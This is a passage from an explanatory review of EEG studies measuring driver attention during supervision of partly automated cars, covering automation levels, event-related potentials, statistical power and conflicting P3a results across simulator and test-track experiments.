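# Brain activity and driver attention in the supervision of automated cars

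## Supervising an automated car, and what EEG can record

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, while the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for noticing and correcting its errors. Researchers call this task supervision. The supervisor may not touch the controls for many minutes, yet a single unnoticed error can cause a crash. Most of what researchers know about supervision comes from driving simulators and questionnaires. A smaller and still young body of work uses electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, to track the supervisor's attention while the car drives. *Applications of brain imaging methods in driving behaviour research* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2020) traced EEG studies of drivers back to 1978 but found very little brain imaging of any kind in semi-automated cars.

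### Who watches and who acts

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), three of which are relevant here.

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system reaches its limits |
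|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The car | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, under set conditions | The car | The driver, after a request from the car |
| 4, high automation | The car, under set conditions | The car | The car, which can bring itself to a safe stop |

At Level 2, the driver still has to look out for other road users and decide how to respond to them. *Levels of Automation*, from the United States road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor". PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says this applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals.

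iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the text of an edition that SAE issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, contains worked cases for the higher levels. A Level 3 car that handles motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene and asks the driver to take over. It must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 vehicle that suffers a failure in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder and parks without anyone's help. Level 2 drivers have no such cushion. Under the same standard, a momentary lapse that stems from the limits of a Level 2 design does not even count as a system failure, and the driver may get no message when, say, the car misreads a worn lane marking.

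An automation level describes the role that the designers expect of the driver, whatever the driver actually does. In SAE's example, someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. For *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) tested Level 2 and Level 3 on a German test track using the same car, automation settings, route and speed. For Level 2 they told participants to watch the car constantly, and for Level 3 they told them to relax unless the car called on them. Apart from one staged error, only the instruction differed. Strictly, then, supervision is part of the driver's role at Level 2, although researchers often call the Level 3 driver a supervisor too.

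Psychologists recognised the difficulty of the job decades before such cars went on sale. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate, including detecting and repairing the machine's failures. Operators are badly prepared for these tasks because manual skill fades without use and a feel for the current state of the process takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get that feel. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic control can also hide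 a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, may require the most operator training.

The half-hour figure is at best a rough guide for driving, because traffic gives a driver more to look at than a steady control panel does. But a car is harder to supervise in another respect. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, with no human involved, to failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. At Level 2, the driver has to handle some failures that develop this quickly, in a car that covers 33 metres every second at 120 km/h. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability, since the usual remedies depend on people's ability to adapt.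 This objection is relevant to research on driver attention, which mostly looks for lapses.

### Why the car's path stops revealing the driver

In manual driving, inattention affects how the car moves. Zhang and Eskandarian (2020), in *A Survey and Tutorial of EEG-Based Brain Monitoring for Driver State Analysis*, report that most studies find more steering movement as drowsiness grows, and researchers commonly use lane departures and reaction times to grade it. Once the car keeps itself in the lane, steering and lane position reflect its controller, and the car follows the same line whether the supervisor is alert or half asleep. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, point out that a loss of attention can therefore stay hidden until the driver has to act, which may be too late.

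Researchers can get around this by making the car fail and seeing who notices. About seven minutes into Figalová and colleagues' Level 2 drive, a safety driver in the passenger seat triggered a slow drift to the right, and six participants missed it. The test is realistic, but it gives only one result per drive and reveals little about the minutes before. Staging more failures would undermine the test, because people stop trusting a system that they often see fail, as Bainbridge had already warned. Drivers fill in questionnaires only afterwards, and they may underestimate how much effort passive watching takes. Cameras in driver monitoring systems can follow the eyes and head continuously, but a daydreaming driver may be looking straight at the road.

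Researchers also want to know what kind of inattention they are measuring. Solís-Marcos and colleagues separate several explanations. In complacency, drivers trust the car to cope and so put less effort into watching it. In underload, the task demands so little that drivers put in less effort, or their attentional capacity itself temporarily shrinks. In fatigue, prolonged monitoring tires drivers even though the work is light. Underload should appear within minutes, whereas fatigue should build up over the drive. The team therefore used six drives of five to six minutes each, shuffled their order, and never let anyone do three automated ones in a row. A measure that can separate these explanations has to work minute by minute, without requiring the driver to do anything that automation has made unnecessary. EEG comes closer to this than the alternatives do, but its signal is noisy and ambiguous.

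### What the electrodes pick up

Nerve cells in the brain's outer layer, the cortex, produce small electrical currents when they receive signals from one another. When many cells do this together, the voltage on the scalp changes by millionths of a volt, or microvolts (µV). As *Picking Your Brains* explains, EEG measures the difference in voltage between two electrodes, so every recording depends on a reference point. For example, Solís-Marcos and colleagues used the earlobes, and Figalová and colleagues used the average of all electrodes.

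Electrodes sit in a cap at positions set by the international 10–20 system, named for its spacings of 10% and 20% of the distance between landmarks on the head. The letters in each electrode's label give its region: F for frontal, C for central, P for parietal (towards the back of the crown) and O for occipital (at the rear). Odd numbers are on the left and even numbers on the right, as *Using Black Hole Algorithm to Improve EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* explains, and a "z" marks the midline. Fz is therefore in the middle of the front of the head, and Pz is well behind it.

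EEG's main strength is its precise timing. The two driving teams sampled the voltage 500 and 1,000 times a second, fast enough to follow a response that lasts a tenth of a second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the other common method in driving research, tracks blood oxygen and can't be used in a moving car because people must lie motionless inside a scanner.

There are two main ways to analyze the recording. The first treats it as a mixture of rhythms and measures the strength, or power, of each. *Is EEG Suitable for Marketing Research?* defines delta as 0.5 to 4 cycles per second (Hz), theta as 5 to 7, alpha as 8 to 14, beta as 15 to 30 and gamma as 30 to 50. Other papers use different limits, and studies of driving usually take alpha as about 8 to 12 Hz and theta as about 4 to 8 Hz. These differences make results harder to compare, since activity at 13 Hz can count as alpha in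 one paper and beta in another. Alpha and theta recur in work on supervision. Alpha power often rises when visual attention falls, and theta power over the front of the head often rises with mental effort.

### Responses to single events

The second way of reading EEG is to measure the brain's response to an event whose timing is known, such as a tone or a swerve. Researchers cut out the stretch of recording around each occurrence, line the stretches up and average them. This produces an event-related potential (ERP), a curve with peaks and troughs over the second or so after the event. Researchers name each peak or trough, called a component, by its polarity (N for negative, P for positive) and its order or timing, and they treat its size as a rough measure of how much processing the event received.

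| Component | Typical timing | Where it is largest | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 75 to 150 ms after the event | Front and centre | Early perception of the event |
| N2 | About 200 to 400 ms | Often front and centre | Conflict with expectation |
| P3a | About 300 ms | Front and centre | Attention drawn to something novel |
| P3b | About 300 to 700 ms | Centre and parietal | Evaluation of an event that matters to the task |
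| Error-related potential | About 50 ms after one's own wrong response, with a later positive wave | Front and centre first, then parietal | Registration of an error |

These windows are conventions that each team adjusts. Solís-Marcos and colleagues looked for P3 between 250 and 400 ms, and two of the exercise experiments in *State of the art and future directions for measuring event-related potentials* used 300 to 430 ms and 350 to 700 ms. Many driving papers also use "P3" without specifying which of the two is meant, so the reader has to work it out from the electrodes and the task.

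Researchers usually evoke a P3 in the car with the oddball task, which mixes rare, different sounds into a stream of identical ones. In the active version, the driver presses a button for each rare tone, and the response resembles a P3b because the tone matters to the driver. In the passive version, the driver ignores the sounds, and the rare ones include unexpected sounds such as laughter or a helicopter, which evoke a P3a. Researchers use these responses to sounds unrelated to traffic to estimate indirectly how the driver divides attention between the drive and everything else.

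Error-related potentials are more directly relevant to supervision, since noticing errors is the supervisor's job. The classic response follows a person's own mistake in a fast button-pressing task, such as the one in *Neuroscience from the comfort of your home* that produced the negative peak at about 50 ms in the table. That figure doesn't apply when a supervisor watches the car make a mistake, because there is no button press and researchers have to time the response from the car's action. Errors are also rare, so there are few responses to average. In *Internal Consistency of Event-Related Potentials Associated with Cognitive Control*, the average for people's own errors became stable after about eight errors, which is encouraging, but detecting a small difference between two conditions is harder than getting a stable average.

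### Why one driver is harder to read than thirty

ERP components are small compared with the background EEG. Averaging across trials helps because the response recurs at the same delay after each event, while unrelated activity is positive on some trials and negative on others and largely cancels out. The remaining noise equals the standard deviation across single trials divided by the square root of the number of trials.

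Here is an illustrative calculation. The 90 sounds and 30 people match the design of Figalová and colleagues, while the single-trial noise of 10 µV is an assumption:

- one person: 10 µV ÷ √90 ≈ 1.05 µV
- average of 30 people: 1.05 µV ÷ √30 ≈ 0.19 µV

An effect of half a microvolt is about two and a half times the noise in the group average but less than half the noise in any one driver's average. It can therefore be detected in the group average but not in a single driver's.

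The example is generous, because it supposes that everyone has the same true effect. People differ, and Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, give the fuller formula for the spread in a sample:

σₛ = √(σ_b² + σ_w² ÷ k)

Here σ_b is the true spread between people, σ_w is the noise within one person and k is the number of trials. If drivers' true effects vary with a spread of 1 µV, the group noise in the example rises from 0.19 to about 0.27 µV, and no number of sounds could bring it below 0.18 µV. Most studies also compare two conditions, each with its own noise, which raises the figure to about 0.33 µV. With that much noise, a study of 30 people could easily miss an effect of half a microvolt.

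Real recordings can be cleaner than this. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an analysis of a half-microvolt effect in 24 people, where raising the number of trials from 45 to 90 increased the chance of detecting it from about 54% to about 89%. Detecting an effect in one person takes more trials. Schupp, Flösch and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention*, tested 17 people individually with roughly 500 usable trials per condition. The P3 to target pictures was significant in both sessions for 76% of them. The proportion can be much lower with fewer trials. *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components within a “one‐picture‐per‐emotion‐category” protocol* reports that, with as few as 100 trials per condition, a late response to emotional pictures reached significance in only 38% or 31% of people, depending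 on the picture. These people were sitting still in a laboratory. A system that reads one driver's brain in real time has far less data for each decision, so its designers must rely on pattern-recognition methods instead of plain averaging.

Averaging also assumes that the brain responds every time. Fedorov, Levichkina and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a single trial impact on the amplitude*, point out that in complex networks a response may appear under some conditions and be absent under others. If a supervising driver's P3 is one fifth smaller on average, this could mean slightly weaker attention throughout, or full attention four times out of five and none on the fifth. The second case is more worrying, but the averages look alike.

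### Artefacts, blurred sources and reverse inference

Electrodes on the scalp also pick up electrical activity from the eyes and from muscles in the face, jaw and neck. Zhang and Eskandarian note that much of this interference shares its frequencies with the brain signal, so a simple filter cannot remove it. Researchers commonly use independent component analysis, which splits the recording into statistically separate sources, and discard the sources that look like blinks or muscle activity. The separation is an estimate and leaves some contamination. After cleaning their recordings this way and removing bad stretches, Figalová and colleagues analysed 84% of their recorded segments.

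Contamination is a more serious problem when it differs between conditions, because it can then be mistaken for a result, whereas random contamination only reduces the amount of usable data. People who drive manually turn the wheel and check their mirrors, while a supervisor may sit still and look elsewhere. Posture alone can have a large effect. In *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*, the share of recordings discarded rose from under 1% when people sat to between 16% and 20% when they stood.

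EEG is also poor at locating the sources of the signals it records. The skull and the fluid around the brain blur the signal, and deep structures contribute little to it. A component that is largest at the Fz electrode need not come from the tissue directly below it, so a component's position on the scalp helps to identify it but does not show which brain area produced it.

Reverse inference causes the most trouble in interpreting EEG. This is the step from "inattention raises alpha power" to "alpha power has risen, so this driver is inattentive". Alpha power also rises when people close their eyes, become drowsy, relax, or turn their attention inward to remember or imagine something, and only some of these states are dangerous in someone supervising a car. The inference also depends heavily on the base rate of inattention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver is inattentive for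 10 minutes out of 100, and that alpha power rises in 80% of the inattentive minutes and 30% of the attentive ones. It would then rise in 8 inattentive minutes and 27 attentive ones, so less than a quarter of the rises would indicate real inattention.

P3a has the same problem. Many researchers read a small P3a as evidence that the main task is using up attention and leaves little for stray sounds. Figalová and colleagues caution against applying this interpretation to an easy task like watching a car drive. They cite experienced meditators, whose P3a to distracting sounds shrank during meditation, when no demanding task was competing for their attention. A small P3a in a supervisor could therefore mean that they are busy or that they have withdrawn attention from their surroundings. To tell which, a study needs evidence besides the amplitude, such as reaction times, sleepiness ratings or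 a missed error.

### Simulator, test track and public road

Most studies in the field use simulators because researchers can repeat an event exactly and stage failures without hurting anyone. Solís-Marcos and colleagues seated 20 young adults in front of five screens that filled 190 degrees of view and showed a simulated rural road with light oncoming traffic. The researchers could set the speed at 70 or 120 km/h and let the car wander slightly in its lane. But nobody can crash in a stationary simulator, and a person who knows this may supervise differently. Figalová and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which found that simulators and real cars gave different results for speed, lane position, eye fixations, heart rate and mental workload.

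On a test track, researchers can study people in a moving car while keeping most of their experimental control. Figalová and colleagues used a former military landing strip because legal and technical constraints kept them off public roads. The car drove loops of about two kilometres, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends. Participants felt real motion, but they met no ordinary traffic and had a safety driver beside them, so the consequences of a lapse in attention were small.

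Only public roads combine real consequences with unpredictable traffic. But researchers cannot responsibly make a car swerve there at a chosen moment, and no two participants meet the same situation. Recording is also harder. Cables sway, and the dry electrodes that Zhang and Eskandarian consider more practical on the road are noisier than electrodes with conductive gel. In 2020 they preferred wired caps to wireless ones because they worried about interference and lost data, but that advice may be out of date. *Evaluating portable EEG* compared a wired amplifier with two wireless ones. One wireless system measured the amplitudes of several components, including N2 and P3, with less error than the wired one, and the other had more error. If a road study fails to reproduce a simulator result, the drivers may have been more attentive on the road, or the recording may have been too noisy to show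 the effect.

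## Brain responses to sounds while the car drives itself

Three experiments compared manual with automated driving by measuring the brain's responses to sounds unrelated to traffic. Two found smaller responses when the car drove itself, and one found larger responses. The disagreement is hard to settle because the response can be small either when the driver is busy supervising the car or when the driver is disengaged.

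### How a stray sound becomes a measure

The usual reasoning treats attention as a limited budget, so a harder drive should leave a smaller response to irrelevant sounds.

Older studies mostly had people press a button in response to the sounds. Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang (2016), in *Steering Demands Diminish the Early-P3, Late-P3 and RON Components*, explain the drawbacks of this method: a second task interferes with the first, people divide their effort between the two as they please, and the result may reflect the combination of tasks instead of steering alone. Sounds that people can ignore avoid these problems, provided they are striking enough to attract attention.

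In the model that Scheer and colleagues use, the brain processes an unexpected sound in three stages. The first is detection, at roughly 100 to 150 ms. The brain tracks regularities in background sound even while a person concentrates on something else, and a sound that breaks the pattern evokes a negative deflection called the mismatch negativity, close in time to the N1. The second stage is evaluation, at about 250 to 400 ms, when attention turns towards the sound and the P3a appears. The third is reorienting, at about 500 to 600 ms, when attention returns to the task and another negative wave appears, the reorienting negativity. To isolate these responses, researchers subtract the response to the common tone from the response to the rare sound.

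To see which stages steering affects, Scheer and colleagues had 24 people use a joystick to keep a randomly tilting line level, or watch a recording of the same display. One in ten sounds was an environmental noise such as laughter, and one in ten was a rare beep. For the environmental sounds, steering reduced an early part of the P3a (280 to 330 ms), a later part (330 to 430 ms) and the reorienting negativity, but did not significantly change the mismatch negativity. So the brain still registered the sound but processed it less afterwards. Steering had no significant effect on the response to the rare beeps at any stage. Scheer and colleagues attributed this to the beeps being too dull to draw much attention even from people who were only watching.

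When the line was harder to control, more participants showed the reduction. This is expected if attention is limited, but two later experiments with words fit that idea less well. In *The effect of cognitive load on auditory susceptibility during automated driving*, Van der Heiden, Kenemans and colleagues (2021) tested 24 people in a simulated automated car. The participants heard nouns and either repeated each one or produced a verb for its use, such as "cut" for "knife". The P3a was smaller with the word task than without it, but producing a verb reduced it no more than repeating the noun did.

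Janssen, Schutte and Kenemans (2024), in *Does level of cognitive load affect susceptibility?*, added a condition in which people only listened to the noun. They tested two groups of 16, with probe sounds immediately after the noun or 200 ms later. The P3a fell when people had to speak, whether they repeated a word or thought of a new one, but not when they only listened. A separate negative wave overlapped with the P3a and distorted its measured size, so they had to correct for it. They concluded that cognitive load does not affect the P3a, and that having to respond aloud has the most pronounced effect.

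If this is right, the P3a is a poor measure of how hard someone is thinking, though it might still show whether they are busy producing a response. This matters for every comparison between driving and watching, because only the person steering is moving all the time. Harder steering also takes more movement, so the joystick results cannot separate the effect of thinking harder from the effect of moving more.

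### Smaller responses in automated driving

Solís-Marcos and colleagues used the active oddball task. Their 20 simulator drivers heard one tone per second through loudspeakers and pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they heard the higher of two tones, which was one time in five. Each drive included five minutes of the task, or about 60 target tones. The six drives covered manual and partially automated driving, each at three speeds. The researchers warned participants that the automated car was not fully reliable. When it wandered in its lane, drivers could correct it or wait for it to recover.

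The P3 to the target tones was smaller under partial automation, with a partial eta squared of 0.245. This statistic is the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the analysis sets the other factors aside, and a quarter counts as a large effect. The printed numbers don't quite fit together, though. Partial eta squared for a comparison of two conditions is

ηp² = F ÷ (F + error degrees of freedom)

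The paper gives an F value of 5.181 with 38 error degrees of freedom, which would make the effect size (partial eta squared) 0.12. An effect size of 0.245 would require 16 error degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 17 participants. The P3 comparison may therefore include fewer than 20 people, though it would be significant with either 16 or 38 degrees of freedom.

The drivers' other responses to the tones did not change. Accuracy was about 99% in every condition, average reaction times were between 363 and 377 ms, and the N1 was about the same in manual and automated driving. Drivers rated fast drives as more demanding than slow ones, and manual driving as more demanding than automated driving, but speed did not affect the P3. Sleepiness ratings did not differ between manual and automated driving, which is evidence against fatigue as the cause of the smaller P3, although the P3 did decline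 over the session.

The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that attention was sufficient. Drivers scored close to the maximum in all six conditions, so a moderate loss of attention might not have lowered their scores. The unchanged N1 is also limited evidence, because the experiment had only enough people to detect large effects. Solís-Marcos and colleagues also suggest that N1 effects may take longer than five minutes to develop.

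In their test-track study, Figalová and colleagues did not ask drivers to respond to the sounds. Thirty drivers wore headphones and heard 630 sounds in each of three drives of about 17 minutes. Ninety of these were environmental noises from the same 30 recordings that Scheer and colleagues had used. The researchers measured the P3a over the front and centre of the head, from about 329 to 379 ms after each sound. It averaged 1.44 µV in manual driving, 1.05 µV in Level 2 and 0.92 µV in Level 3.

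Figalová and colleagues had expected no difference between manual driving and Level 2, and a larger P3a in Level 3, where the driver has least to do. Neither prediction held. The difference from manual driving was reasonably clear in Level 3 (p = .011) but marginal in Level 2 (p = .045), the level that involves supervision in the strict sense. They acknowledge that noise from the surroundings probably made their recordings less sensitive, and they did not test Level 2 against Level 3.

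Drivers rated Level 2 about as mentally demanding as manual driving, and Level 3 as less demanding than both. Their average ratings were 6.8 for manual driving, 7.4 for Level 2 and 3.8 for Level 3. The P3a, however, was much closer to Level 3 than to manual driving when drivers used Level 2, so it did not seem to track perceived demand.

A few of the six drivers who failed to correct the staged lane drift may have noticed it and chosen to wait, since it posed no immediate danger. The safety driver steered the car back without explaining why, to avoid disturbing the recording. Knowing whether these six had an unusually small P3a would help, but Figalová and colleagues report no such comparison, and six people would be too few to support a firm conclusion.

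### The simulator result that points the other way

Figalová and colleagues contrast their findings with four earlier experiments, which they describe as showing a larger P3a in automated than in manual driving. Only one of the four compared automated with manual driving, so the conflict is narrower than they suggest. Of the other three, Scheer and colleagues used a line on a screen instead of an automated car. The 2021 word experiment compared automated driving with and without a verbal task, and an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues compared manual driving with sitting in front of a stationary simulator.

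In *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018) tested 18 students aged 20 to 25 at a desktop simulator with a 29-inch screen and a gaming steering wheel. In the manual condition, the students drove along a single-lane road, up a ramp onto a motorway with other traffic, and off again. In the "autonomous" condition, they watched a recording of an experimenter driving the same route, and in the stationary condition they looked at a still image from the simulator. Each condition ran for four blocks of about five minutes, with 13 environmental sounds per block.

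The P3a averaged 10.3 µV for the still image, 7.8 µV for automated driving and 6.2 µV for manual driving. The difference between the still image and manual driving was large (d = 1.21, more than one standard deviation). The difference between automated and manual driving was moderate (d = 0.51) and only just significant (p = .048).

| Study | Setting | What the driver did with the sounds | Manual driving | Automated driving | p value |
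|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solís-Marcos and colleagues | Simulator, rural road | Pressed a button for target tones | Larger P3 | Smaller P3 | below .05 |
| Figalová and colleagues, Level 2 | Real car, test track | Ignored them | 1.44 µV | 1.05 µV | .045 |
| Figalová and colleagues, Level 3 | Real car, test track | Ignored them | 1.44 µV | 0.92 µV | .011 |
| van der Heiden and colleagues | Desktop simulator, motorway loop | Half pressed a button for one kind of tone, half ignored all sounds | 6.2 µV | 7.8 µV | .048 |

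The voltages in the table can be compared only within a row. Van der Heiden and colleagues measured against electrodes behind the ears, whereas Figalová and colleagues measured against the average of all electrodes, which usually makes a response over the front of the head look smaller. Automated driving raised the P3a by about 26% in the desktop simulator, and Level 2 lowered it by about 27% on the track. Each effect was barely significant, so both might be real, but either could be a chance result.

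Figalová and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to the difference between simulators and real cars. That cannot fully explain it, because Solís-Marcos and colleagues also used a simulator and found a smaller P3 under automation. Van der Heiden and colleagues cite a doctoral thesis in which Wester found that manual driving reduces the P3a both on the road and in a simulator. At least the effect of driving compared with doing nothing, then, seems to occur in real cars too.

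The button press does not obviously explain the studies' different results either. In van der Heiden and colleagues' experiment, the nine people who pressed a button for one kind of tone had a larger P3a to the environmental sounds than the nine who ignored everything (9.6 against 6.6 µV), but the three driving conditions ranked in the same order by P3a size in both groups. The type of P3 might still explain the results, since automation could in principle affect the P3a and P3b differently. Solís-Marcos and colleagues measured the response to a task-relevant tone, probably a P3b, while the two other teams measured a P3a to irrelevant sounds.

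The automated conditions also had little in common. Van der Heiden and colleagues tried to make their recording pass for a live automated drive by including the simulator's start-up screens and telling the students to stay focused on the screen and keep their hands on the wheel. But the students had no errors to correct, so the condition resembles riding as a passenger more than supervising. Participants on the test track sat in a moving prototype, and none had used an automated car before.

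### Three explanations and the results they fail to cover

Competition for limited resources explains the desktop simulator results well. Viewing a still image takes almost no attention, watching a video of a drive takes some, and driving takes the most, so the P3a should shrink in that order, as it did. This account can explain the other two experiments only if supervising takes more attention than driving.

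Some evidence supports that assumption. Solís-Marcos and colleagues review laboratory studies in which people who watched for rare events over long periods found the work demanding. Figalová and colleagues describe an on-road study by Kim and colleagues in which Level 2 driving felt more demanding than manual driving, although the drivers were eight members of the project team. But the assumption fails for Level 3. Figalová and colleagues told drivers to relax during Level 3 driving, and the drivers rated it the easiest of the three tasks, but their P3a was still well below the manual level.

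The underload theories predict a smaller response under automation from the start. In their malleable attentional resources theory, Young and Stanton propose that attentional capacity shrinks temporarily to fit an easy task. As evidence, they found that drivers doing a visual side task in a simulator had to look at it longer for each correct answer as the level of automation rose, as if they had less attention to apply. In Hancock and Warm's effort-regulation account, capacity stays the same, but people put in less effort when a task demands less. A person can restore effort at will, whereas shrunken capacity would take time to recover.

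Solís-Marcos and colleagues consider both accounts compatible with their data. They could not confirm Young and Stanton's version, because reduced capacity should have worsened performance on the tones, and it did not worsen. Lower effort could explain why the P3 fell while accuracy stayed high, since the tones took little effort to classify.

The still image is a serious problem for both underload accounts. Looking at a picture of a road for five minutes is less demanding than any drive, yet it produced the largest P3a. Figalová and colleagues suggest that people looking at the picture are bored and welcome the sounds as a distraction. If so, an easy task can raise the response as well as lower it, and an underload theory has to explain when each happens. The Level 2 result on the test track is also hard for underload to explain, because the P3a fell even though drivers reported as much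 effort as in manual driving. They may have underestimated their effort, but then the task was harder than they thought, and underload is even less likely.

Figalová and colleagues prefer a third explanation based on relevance. People can direct attention according to their goals, and manual drivers have reason to listen to their surroundings because a horn or a siren may call for action and sound helps them keep track of how the car is moving. In an automated car, drivers may turn their attention to the displays and alerts inside, and outside noises may matter less to them. The sound of a helicopter or a laugh would then evoke a smaller P3a even if the driver had no shortage of attentional capacity.

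Relevance can change the response to a sound. In *From beeps to streets* (2025), listeners heard the same sounds with and without an instruction to attend to them. Attending raised the P3 by 3.3 µV for a bell in a street soundscape and by 3.0 µV for tones in a plain laboratory sequence. Both increases came later than a typical P3a, so they show how relevance affects the evaluation of a target and only indirectly support the same effect on stray noises. The larger P3a among van der Heiden and colleagues' button-pressers is more direct evidence, because listening for one kind of tone seems to have made those people more responsive to sounds in general.

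But relevance cannot explain why the P3 fell in Solís-Marcos and colleagues' experiment, where drivers had to press a button for the target tones in every drive, so the tones were equally relevant with and without automation. The relevance explanation also fits Level 3 better than Level 2. A Level 2 supervisor must still notice hazards, so an approaching siren should matter almost as much as it does to someone steering. Figalová and colleagues also played their noises through headphones, told drivers that the noises were unimportant, and repeated each one nine times over the three drives. Manual drivers may not have kept treating them as possible information about the road.

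No single explanation covers all the results, and a mixture is most plausible. Manual driving was probably harder in the desktop simulator, where students with at most six years of driving experience had to join a motorway with an unfamiliar wheel, than on an almost empty rural road or a familiar loop at 50 km/h. Competition would then reduce the P3a during manual driving in the simulator but hardly at all in the other two settings, where some other effect of automation could become visible. That effect could be novelty, as Figalová and colleagues suggest that the excitement of a first ride in an automated car may have absorbed attention. Novelty could explain why Levels 2 and 3 gave similar results on the track even though drivers found one much harder than the other. A video on a desktop screen would hardly have had the same effect. If novelty is the cause, the reduction should fade with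 experience, which none of these experiments tested.

### Opposite readings of the same change

The meaning of a small P3 depends heavily on the comparison condition. Van der Heiden and colleagues found a smaller P3a during automated driving than with a still image, and took this as a sign that being driven engages people enough to use up attention. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found a smaller P3 during automated driving than during manual driving, and drew nearly the opposite conclusion, taking it as a sign that people engage less when the car drives itself.

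Both teams nevertheless see a safety risk, because an alert may fail if the supervisor is too absorbed in the road to register sounds. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (2015) supports this concern with a task in which people responded to rare tones. A high mental load made them miss more tones and reduced their P3, and each person's average P3 correlated with how often they missed the tones. In his doctoral thesis, *Auditory alerts and driving*, van der Heiden likewise concluded that automated driving and mentally demanding tasks can both make the brain less responsive to sounds.

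A supervisor who has withdrawn attention altogether may also miss an alert, and might not notice the drifting car in the first place. That supervisor needs something to do, whereas one who is absorbed in watching the road needs fewer demands or a more conspicuous alert. A monitoring system that treated every small P3 as a sign of withdrawal could interrupt the drivers who were watching most carefully.

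An experiment to distinguish these interpretations would have to measure attention to the road and to sounds at the same time. Drivers could supervise a car on a test track over several sessions, so that the novelty wears off, and also drive it manually. Small, harmless road events, such as a brief wobble in the lane or a brake light ahead, would occur often enough for researchers to average the brain's responses to them. Drivers would press a button when they noticed one. The sounds would include traffic noises, chimes from inside the car and noises unrelated to traffic or the car. The researchers would add traffic in some drives and pay drivers for each event they noticed in others.

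| If the P3a to sounds is smaller under automation because of | Response to road events | Adding traffic | Paying for events noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, with the supervisor busy watching | Stays large | Reduces the response to sounds further | Reduces the response to sounds further |
| Shrunken capacity | Falls too | Restores both responses, after a delay | Changes little |
| Reduced effort | Falls too | Restores both responses | Restores both responses quickly |
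| Lower relevance of outside sounds | Stays large | Raises the response to traffic noises only | Changes little |

The chimes are a further check on relevance. If attention moves inside the car under automation, the response to the chimes should hold steady or grow while the response to outside noises falls. Testing people as passengers, with nothing to watch for, would show how much of any difference comes from steering movements alone.

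Having drivers search for road events and press a button might remove the inattention under study, because Van der Heiden and colleagues' results suggest that a simple task can make people more responsive to sounds generally. Comparing drives with and without the button would show whether it does. The experiment would also need more drivers than earlier ones. The Level 2 contrast on the test track corresponds to a d of roughly 0.37, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 60 drivers, compared with the 30 in Figalová and colleagues' study. Testing whether traffic or payment changes the effect would take even more.

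## Brain rhythms during supervision, in simulators and on real roads

Playing sounds to measure attention may change the state that researchers want to observe. Measuring brain rhythms avoids this problem because researchers can compute alpha and theta power from any stretch of a drive, including one in which nothing happens.

Two groups have used these rhythms to test whether people who supervise a partly automated car are less engaged than people who drive it themselves. In a simulator in Oldenburg, Germany, alpha power over the parietal part of the head was about 55% higher under partial automation, which suggests that people were less engaged when supervising. On interstate highways around Salt Lake City, researchers from the University of Utah found almost no difference, first in 71 drivers and later in another 30.

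### From a stretch of EEG to a single number

To compute band power, researchers clean the recording and cut it into short pieces called epochs. A Fourier transform then breaks each epoch into sine waves of different frequencies. The power at each frequency depends on the square of its wave's height. Averaging the power values between 8 and 12 Hz over many epochs gives the alpha power for that part of the drive.

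Rhythms unrelated to the event cancel out when epochs are averaged into an ERP, but power does not, because squaring makes every value positive. Researchers can therefore average power without aligning the epochs to an event.

The length of the epoch sets how finely the method can separate frequencies:

spacing between frequencies = 1 ÷ length of the epoch

The Utah team used one-second epochs, which give one value per hertz, or five values in the alpha band. The Oldenburg team used ten-second epochs, which give finer steps, but this makes little difference for a band 4 Hz wide.

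The scale can matter more. The Oldenburg team converted power to decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit:

power in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power)

A difference in decibels therefore corresponds to a ratio, and 3 dB is roughly a doubling. The Utah team reported plain power, where people with strong alpha rhythms dominate the average. If one driver's alpha rises from 1 to 1.5 units under automation and another's falls from 6 to 5.5, the plain average stays at 3.5 units. In decibels, the changes are +1.76 and −0.38, an average rise of 0.69 dB, or about 17%. The two scales can give different results when drivers react differently, although a rise of 55% in every driver would appear on both.

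Both teams take high parietal alpha as a sign of low visual attention, but they interpret frontal theta differently. The Utah researchers treat it as a measure of mental workload and expected it to fall if automation made the driver's job easier. The Oldenburg researchers associate it with mental fatigue, so it would rise as a supervisor tires. Either a rise or a fall in theta can therefore count as evidence that automation affects the driver, which makes theta hard to interpret without other measures. The Oldenburg team also measured frontal beta, which they interpret as a sign of the effort to stay alert despite growing fatigue.

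### An hour in the dark

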